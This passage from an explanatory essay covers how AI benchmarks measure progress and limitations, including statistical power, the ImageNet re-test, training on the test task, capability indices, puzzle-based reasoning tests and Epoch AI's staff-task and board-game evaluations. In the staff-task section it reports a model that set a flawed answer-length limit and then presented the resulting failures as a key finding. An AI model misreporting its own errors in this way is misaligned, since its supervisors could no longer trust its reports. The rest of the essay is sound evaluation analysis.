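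| Rise to detect | Separate questions, per model | Same questions for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 81% | about 25,000 | about 3,900, if the models differ on 5% of questions |
| 98% to 98.1% | about 300,000 | about 39,000, if they differ on 0.5% |

The figure of 3,900 examples fits Bowman and Dahl's estimate that a few thousand would usually be enough to detect the rise to 81%. The number needed would increase a hundredfold if the models differed on the same share of questions in both cases. But two models with accuracies of 98% and 98.1% cannot differ on 5% of the questions, because together they fail at most 3.9%.

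Their practical advice survives the correction. Even 39,000 questions is nearly three times the size of MMLU, which has 14,042, so makers will often do better to write harder questions than to add more easy ones. (Bowman and Dahl oppose finding hard questions by picking the ones that a particular model fails.)

How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. The review of recent work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so chance differences can be mistaken for progress.

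Many score gaps on leaderboards are too small to show reliably which model is better. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. In one public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). Suppose two models have true accuracies of about 80% that differ by one point, and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 200 questions. The observed gap would have to be at least about eight points to count as significant, so any significant gap would be at least about eight times the true difference, and it might even favour the worse model.

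### New questions, same order

A clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this was true of ImageNet, the most famous benchmark in image recognition. Researchers had competed on the same pictures for almost a decade, and many people suspected them of tuning their models to those particular pictures.

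The team built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and used only ones uploaded at around the same time. They then paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed each kind of object, and chose 10,000 of those.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both sets. The original leader dropped to third and the model in fourth place rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new pictures, so the swap means little. A straight line fitted the results well:

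new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

If researchers had been tuning their models more and more closely to the old pictures, the later models should have gained less on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old pictures came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely explanation, although they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

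They thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. To check, they made two more test sets from the same collection, choosing pictures that a larger share of the workers had matched to the right object.

| Average share of workers who picked the picture | Average change from original accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures, but the average score varied by 14 points across them, about as much as scores varied among all the models that came after AlexNet. An ImageNet score of 83% therefore depended partly on how the workers had filtered the pictures. Claims that a model had passed human accuracy needed care for the same reason. Claims that one model was better than another were much more reliable, provided their scores were not too close.

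### Why rankings may explain the success of benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test set away, because repeated use would make the scores unreliable. Instead, they put it on the internet and used it constantly. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, according to the theory, they should not have worked.

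His explanation is that researchers mostly needed the rankings. A researcher choosing between two neural network designs needs to know which is better, and scores that are ten points too high for both don't affect that choice. On this view, the exact accuracies were never the main scientific result, since they change even between similar datasets.

Much of his evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers often tried out model designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, before moving to ImageNet, and the designs rank in largely the same order on both. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

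This is good evidence that the competition found better designs, but only because every design learned from the same training data, so differences in the scores came mainly from the designs. Today's language models don't all learn from the same data, and Hardt accepts that this weakens his argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

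Combining many tasks causes another problem. Some leaderboards rank models by their average place across tasks, and adding weak models can change that ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If they are the only models, A's places are 1, 1 and 2, and it wins. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67. B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

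### Training on the test task

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. In the ImageNet re-test, years of competition left the ranking mostly intact. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found a much larger effect in language models.

The researchers distinguish training on the test task from contamination. A developer who trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions has prepared it for MMLU, even if none of those questions come from MMLU. They regard such training as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons unfair if some developers do more of it than others.

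Researchers tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions or chat. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

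To test whether practice could have caused the original gap, the researchers gave the extra training to one copy of each older model. This produced gaps of about 9 and 22 points between the copies, close to the gaps between old and new models. After further training for both copies, the gaps disappeared.

The format of the questions mattered too. On two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), old and new models did equally well when the researchers measured which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The newer models were better at multiple choice, and they had probably not memorised the answers, since that should have helped in both formats.

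The extra training also changed the ranking of model families. Beforehand, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models outperformed Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the same training computation. By the researchers' measure, progress since November 2023 was five or six times smaller once models had received the extra training.

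The newer models may still have been better. The study compares models at equal training computation, and many of the newer ones were smaller, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. The study also covers only base models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it cannot show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

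Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy, giving every model the same preparation, to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The remedy is a sensible way to compare methods of building models, but someone who will use a model as it comes should prefer the unadjusted score, because the developer's preparation is part of the product. Evaluators must also be able to train the model further to make the adjustment, which rules out some commercial systems.

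### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a small part of the history of AI, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors.

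The method relies on different models having taken some of the same tests. If model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3, the statistical model can use test 2 to compare them and estimate how B would have done on test 1. The December 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

The researchers assume that each model has one number for its capability and each benchmark has one for its difficulty. They connect these numbers to scores with the formula

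score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

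Many sets of numbers would fit equally well. For example, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The researchers therefore fix one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index converts the results to a different scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-5 scores about 150 instead of 2.65.

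The original fit gave GPT-4o a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 33% for GPT-4o, from σ(3 × −0.23), and 88% for GPT-5, from σ(3 × 0.65). Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. To check how well it works, they compared the scores it predicted with the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the two companies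 had different priorities.

The scale is least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the data barely show how far away a high score is, and the researchers think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The available scores also depend partly on which results companies choose to report.

### Why scores rise together

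The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Desai and colleagues studied this pattern in 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 meant to measure safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how each one ranked the models. They excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, leaving 48.

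AI systems' rankings on different kinds of capability test agreed about as well as their rankings on tests of the same kind, with summarisation as the main exception. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank AI systems more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. A statistical model that gave each system a single ability also predicted the system's answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as a model that gave it two.

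The study does not show whether the benchmarks agree because of general ability or because companies work on every field at once, and it did not control for general ability before comparing the benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The biggest models will beat the smallest at almost anything, so the agreement might be weaker among the leading models alone.

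Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how answers are scored. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model, tended to rank models similarly. In a joint analysis, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. This fits the finding about training on the test task, since a model that has practised multiple choice should improve on many multiple-choice tests at once.

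BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to measure something other than bias. It includes questions like "Who is strong?" after a sentence in which Maria and John go to the gym. The right answer is that the reader cannot tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A model with higher BBQ accuracy may therefore reason better without being less biased.

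The agreement between benchmarks makes a combined index more useful for ranking models overall, but it makes each benchmark's label less informative about which ability has improved. A higher score on a "reasoning" test is decent evidence of a better model and much weaker evidence that reasoning in particular has improved. Twenty benchmarks that rise together also don't provide 20 independent confirmations of progress.

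### What a percentage point is worth

Lizka (2026) objects in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that people read meaning into the slopes of scores plotted over time, even though most scores have no natural unit. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions on a science test depend on the gas laws. A model that masters the gas laws gains up to 20 percentage points. If only four questions depended on them, the same learning would add at most 2 points. The test's makers decided how many such questions to include, so a steep rise on the graph may reflect that decision more than how much the model improved.

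A follow-up essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, applies the objection to Epoch's index. With a slope of 1, the index's S-shaped curve treats a rise in score from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. The curve is a reasonable convention, but another could fit the scores about as well and give different distances, so the scores don't prove that the second improvement is twice as large. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models.

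The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast progress appears to be. The index began rising faster in 2024, around the time companies introduced models that write out long chains of reasoning. But test makers were also releasing many new reasoning benchmarks, whose slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The essay suggests that part of the speed-up may come from the tests, though it says the evidence is far from conclusive.

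Progress is hard to measure even in a familiar unit such as minutes. METR, an evaluation group, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's figures were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a scale that counts doublings, the gain was about 1.3 doublings.

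Ho and colleagues found that their capability index is closely related to time horizons. Each increase of 0.55 units on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, so a steady rise on the index appears as exponential growth when progress is measured in minutes. Both graphs can be accurate, but neither can show whether "capability" is growing steadily or exponentially.

The objection is weaker when the tasks are a fair sample of work that someone wants done. If a program fixes 80% of a company's reported bugs instead of 40%, it fixes twice as many. The company still cannot conclude that the program is twice as good at programming.

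Comparisons in time also avoid much of the problem. Counting the months a cheap model took to match last year's leader requires only a reliable ranking and the release dates, so stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the answer. Recht and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their re-test. On a more lenient measure, which gives a model five guesses per picture, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% on the original test to 90% on the re-test. That score put it between the contest winners of 2013 and 2014, a loss of about five years of progress.

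## How a test exposes a limitation

A limitation test starts with a hypothesis about one weakness. Its makers write tasks that a model should fail if it has the weakness and pass if it doesn't. But a model can also fail for unrelated reasons. The question may be unclear or have no solution, or the answer may be longer than the model's output limit.

To rule out other causes of a failure, evaluators use controlled variation, changing one feature of a task while holding the rest fixed to see whether performance changes. They also include controls, which are similar tasks that the weakness should not affect.

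### A worked example

Suppose a law firm suspects that a model misses exceptions in a contract when they are far from the rule they modify. The firm writes 100 leases. Each forbids pets but makes an exception for guide dogs, and the model has to say whether a blind tenant may keep a guide dog. In version A, the exception comes straight after the rule. In version B, ten pages about rent and repairs separate the two.

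The model gets 94 leases right in version A and 61 in version B. The drop fits the hypothesis, but version B is also ten pages longer, and its exception comes near the end. So the firm writes three more versions of every lease.

| Version | Where the exception is | Where the ten extra pages are | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straight after the rule | There are none | 94 |
| B | Ten pages after the rule | Between rule and exception | 61 |
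| C | Straight after the rule | After both | 92 |
| D | Straight after the rule | Before both | 91 |
| E | There is no exception | After the rule | 95 |

The model does almost as well on versions C and D as on A, even though both are as long as B and the exception in D comes as late as it does in B. Distance is therefore the best explanation for the model's lower score on B. Version E is there to detect a model that says yes to any question about guide dogs, since such a model would score 100 on the other four versions and zero on E.

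The firm can also compare versions lease by lease. Suppose the model gets version C right and version B wrong on 34 leases, and the reverse on three. If distance made no difference, those 37 leases should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as lopsided as 34 to 3 would happen by chance about once in eight million tries.

Someone should still read version B, because a guide-dog clause ten pages after the pet rule might not clearly apply to it. If lawyers also get only 65 right, the problem is mostly in the leases. The firm should also test the model with more time to think or a way to search the document. If the score then rises to 93, the model misses distant exceptions only when it has less time to think and no search tool. As with the dictated notes full of similar drug names, the score on leases written to be difficult does not estimate accuracy on ordinary ones.

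### Four tests from 2019 to 2024

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, a test for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models did well on MNLI, the standard dataset for this task, by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of the MNLI training examples that fit the pattern and the wrong answer for 261. For example, it wrongly answers yes when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor".

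The shortcut gives the right answer on half of HANS's 30,000 pairs. Those pairs are the control, because they show whether a model can handle the vocabulary and sentence patterns. BERT, a leading model at the time, scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it got nearly all the control pairs right but scored far below chance on the rest.

Later work showed that this failure varied from one training run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details, such as the order of the training examples. On MNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66%. Tu and colleagues (2020) found that models with better pre-training, such as RoBERTa, scored higher on HANS because they learned more from the few training examples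 that contradicted the shortcut.

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is a procedure for writing such tests. The tester lists the abilities a system needs and writes up to three kinds of test for each. Some tests are simple cases with known answers. Others change the input in a way that should either keep the answer the same or move it in a known direction. One commercial service that labels text as positive or negative failed 76.4% of tests on simple negations such as "I didn't love the flight". The service changed its answer in 20.8% of cases when the researchers swapped one place name for another. When they added an insult to a complaint, its answer moved in the wrong direction 34.6% of the time.

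CheckList has no fixed set of questions for tracking later models, and its failure rates apply only to the templates each tester writes. A 2022 successor, AdaTest, used a language model to suggest new tests. In commercial and research systems across eight tasks, its users found five to ten times as many bugs as people using existing methods.

For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues invented people and facts so that a model could not already know them. They trained GPT-3 on sentences like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt, so the weakness was in what they learned from training and not in their logic.

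The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, which avoids the problem that few web pages mention the parents at all.

GPT-4o still showed the asymmetry. Nie and colleagues (2025) gave models a line from a Chinese poem and asked for the line after it or the line before it. GPT-4o got the next line right about 83% of the time and the previous line 34% of the time. LLaDA, an experimental model that fills in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, scored only about six percentage points lower on previous lines than on next lines, and it beat GPT-4o on previous lines. This supports the idea that the weakness comes from how most language models learn to predict text.

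GSM-Symbolic, from Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), tested whether models could solve school mathematics problems or were only familiar with the ones in GSM8K. The team turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the originals and the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) replied that chance could explain many of the drops, and that the new versions often had larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

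A second experiment had much larger effects. The team added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% to 63%, while the newer o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from about 95% to 77%. The team did not give the altered problems to people, so the study does not show how much more distractible the models were than a human student.

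### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Several members of the same Apple team then tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave up on ordinary mathematics tests. People had done better on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, but models had done worse. One possible reason was that the models had seen the older questions in training, but the team could not confirm this. So they chose four puzzles whose size they could control.

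| Puzzle | Goal | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping them | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
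| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

A simulator checked every move. The team ran 25 attempts per model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to its ordinary model V3.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero, which the team called a collapse. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning as the puzzles grew, even though they were mostly well under their output limit. This was most noticeable in OpenAI's o3-mini.

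Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that had gone viral, but its objections still deserve an answer.

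Lawsen argued that some answers were too long to write. If a move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and by that size Claude's working contained almost no correct solutions. A model might also stop early because a full answer would be very long, and a simulator would count that as a failure. This could explain some of the shorter working, but not illegal moves near the beginning. With 12 disks, Claude went wrong before its fiftieth move.

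Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. For more than three pairs, the boat held three people, and a boat that size can get at most five pairs across. This was a serious mistake in the test, and it makes the results for puzzles with six or more pairs meaningless. But the puzzle with three pairs can be solved, and Claude failed that one too.

Lawsen's remaining objection was that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines every move in Tower of Hanoi's long solutions, while River Crossing's short solutions take some searching to find. Shojaee and colleagues had largely accepted this already. They noted that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing, and suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles were rarer on the web. They also said they were mainly comparing different sizes of the same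 puzzle.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did very well. That shows they could write the method, which is in many programming textbooks, as code. Apple had tested whether they could carry it out move by move.

The word "collapse" can also mislead, because the share of puzzles a model finishes can fall sharply even if the model gets no worse at choosing moves. Suppose a model gets each move right with a probability of 99%, whatever the size of the puzzle. Five disks take 31 moves, so its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99³¹, or 73%. With seven disks it is 28%, with eight it is 8%, and with ten it is less than 0.01%. Shojaee and colleagues point out that Claude got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed earlier with 12. At a 1% error rate, though, about 40% of attempts would go wrong within 50 moves, so only a consistent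 pattern over many attempts would show that the error rate had risen.

The Apple team's strongest remaining point is narrower than their conclusion. Even when given the method and enough room to write, the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long series of simple steps. This matters to anyone who wants a model to follow a procedure without a program to do or check the work.

Later experiments support this narrower version. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. On Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so output length was not the whole explanation. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This mostly removes the evidence of a collapse on that puzzle, but it doesn't show that models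 had become good at the harder searches. Puzzles with that many pairs need a boat that holds at least four people, and with a boat that size, repeating a simple pattern gets everyone across.

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes on long tasks once the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. This is one reason error rates might rise during a long answer. Two months later, Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and took votes among repeated answers. Because their software did the planning and caught the mistakes, the experiment doesn't contradict Apple's result for a single long answer. But a weaker model got past the limitation with better organisation, so it is hard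 to call that limitation fundamental.

### Giving models the staff's work

Puzzles are easy to control, but few jobs resemble them. Epoch AI has instead tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against lists of what they would expect from an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

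In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They caution that this does not mean 65% of the work is ready for automation, because models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human supervisor would have to catch that mistake before the rest of the work was useful.

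In November, Epoch AI graded six models again, including newer versions from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

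The 17-point gap is surprising because the two leading models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2. Models with similar scores on an index of many benchmarks can evidently differ widely on a particular kind of work. But their order on the staff tasks may not be stable. In October the two companies' leading models tied on those tasks, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results can shift an average by several points.

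No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A collection that drops tasks once models can do them will always make models look unready. The result is still good evidence that the remaining tasks need a person, but it is not a good basis for estimating what share of Epoch AI's work does.

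Unlike the leases, these tasks don't isolate the cause of a failure. A graphic can fail because the model misread the data, ignored the house style or tried to fit in too much, and graders have to look at the output to find out which. But these failures matter to an actual employer.

### Learning from practice

EBR-bench, the Epoch AI test in which models repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers, tests the more specific hypothesis that models do not get better with practice. The flat scores at its launch in July fitted this hypothesis, but models might also have learned useful lessons and been unable to apply them. To distinguish between these explanations, Epoch AI gave models a guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives out of 21 but remained far behind that player, so poor note-taking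 was only part of the problem.

The record of play showed other mistakes. Damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds. Models also kept returning to the same few decks, although the game offers 32 basic types and most playthroughs were only for practice. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which helped more than the first, so the results with the first guide had understated what models could do with good advice.

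At launch, the human comparison rested on one experienced player's recollections, and Epoch AI could only guess how beginners would do. From mid-July to mid-August, Epoch AI paid 15 people to play a text version for up to 60 hours each, under conditions close to the models'. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best.

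Learning is harder to compare between people and models. Epoch AI measures a model's gain from practice against a separate short run. People cannot forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI compares their later games with their own first two playthroughs. The players knew that those two games did not count, so they might have tried less hard, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI read through their games and saw no sign of this.

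Generality Labs, an auditing company that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the first version of the test in July. The auditors praised the game as a benchmark but concluded that the test "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up kept models from showing what they could do. For example, the models' notes filled up with anecdotes and contradictions, so the auditors proposed making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

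Both positions make sense, but they lead to different claims. The test shows whether a model learns from practice when left to manage its own notes, though forced reorganisation would bring it closer to showing whether the model can learn from practice at all. The practice gains that appeared by October are impressive partly because models made them without that help.

### What a limitation result should specify

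A claim such as "AI can't plan" or "AI doesn't learn" is too vague to check. A useful report includes the model's name, the test date, a description of the harness, the failure rate, the number of attempts, and people's results on the same tasks. It also shows whether the failure persists when the model gets more time, better instructions or tools. The two best-documented cases above meet these requirements to different degrees.

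| | *The Illusion of Thinking* | EBR-bench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Models and date | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and others, June 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others, July 2026 |
| Harness | One written answer, up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek, no code tools | Simple agent software with rulebook, card database, map and notes |
| Failure | Accuracy near zero above a certain puzzle size | No visible gain over 10 or 30 playthroughs |
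| Number of attempts | 25 per model and puzzle size | One to three runs per model |
| Human comparison | None on the puzzles | One experienced player, 20 of 21 objectives |
| More effort or help | Supplying the method did not help | A strategy guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives |
| Tools | Not tested | Code execution and other harnesses made no significant difference in informal trials |

Stated with these details, the Apple result is that in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved Tower of Hanoi with many more than eight disks when it wrote out its moves without code tools, even with the method in the prompt. A reader can repeat that test on a current model in an afternoon.

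## Choosing questions because models fail them

Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task that models could usually do, and the remaining tasks made models look less ready for office work than they were. Some test makers deliberately filter every question this way, trying each candidate on a model and keeping it only if the model gets it wrong. This is adversarial selection, and researchers call the model the adversary.

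Tests made this way use questions suited to exposing limitations, but their makers often publish a leaderboard, as they would for a test of progress. Much of the dispute about adversarial selection is over whether that leaderboard means anything.

### How the selection works

Test makers can filter a set of existing questions, using a program to discard those that the adversary finds easy. They can also ask people to write new questions while a live model answers them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the second method for the task of judging whether a text implies a sentence. One round went like this:

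1. A paid online worker received a short passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither.
2. The worker wrote a sentence that deserved that label, given the passage.
3. The model judged the sentence, and the worker saw the result. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The team threw out errors that the checkers did not confirm.
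5. The team made a test set entirely from confirmed errors. It then trained a stronger model on the round's other examples, including many that the old model had got right, and used the new model as the next adversary.

In one example, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed it knew the goose's name. This statement follows from the story, but the model answered "neither".

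### The case for it

The method reliably produces hard tests. The first adversary, a BERT model, scored 91% on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, but 0% on the first adversarial test set, because the team had built that set from the model's mistakes.

The errors also helped to train better models. BERT's score on the three rounds combined rose from 20% to 51% after it trained on the new data, while its scores on ordinary tests fell by at most about a point. Fooling the model also became harder. In the first round, 18% of the workers' sentences led to confirmed errors. By the third round, on the same kind of Wikipedia passage, 7% did, and the average number of attempts per passage had risen from 3.4 to 7.4. Nie and colleagues hoped that repeating the process would keep the benchmark from ever saturating.

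Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public website, *Dynabench*, with four language tasks. They argued that a system's worst-case performance matters more than its average in critical applications. For the hate-speech task, trained analysts spent four rounds writing posts that the current model would misjudge. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tried. Because HateCheck was separate from the analysts' work, this result is better evidence of improvement than a higher score on their own posts.

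These tests cost more to make. A checked example for Adversarial NLI cost about a dollar, compared with 50 cents for SNLI, but Kiela and colleagues expected adversarial tests to stay useful for longer. GPT-3 had barely beaten random guessing on Adversarial NLI, and they took this as evidence that models were still far from human performance on the task.

### The case against it as a benchmark

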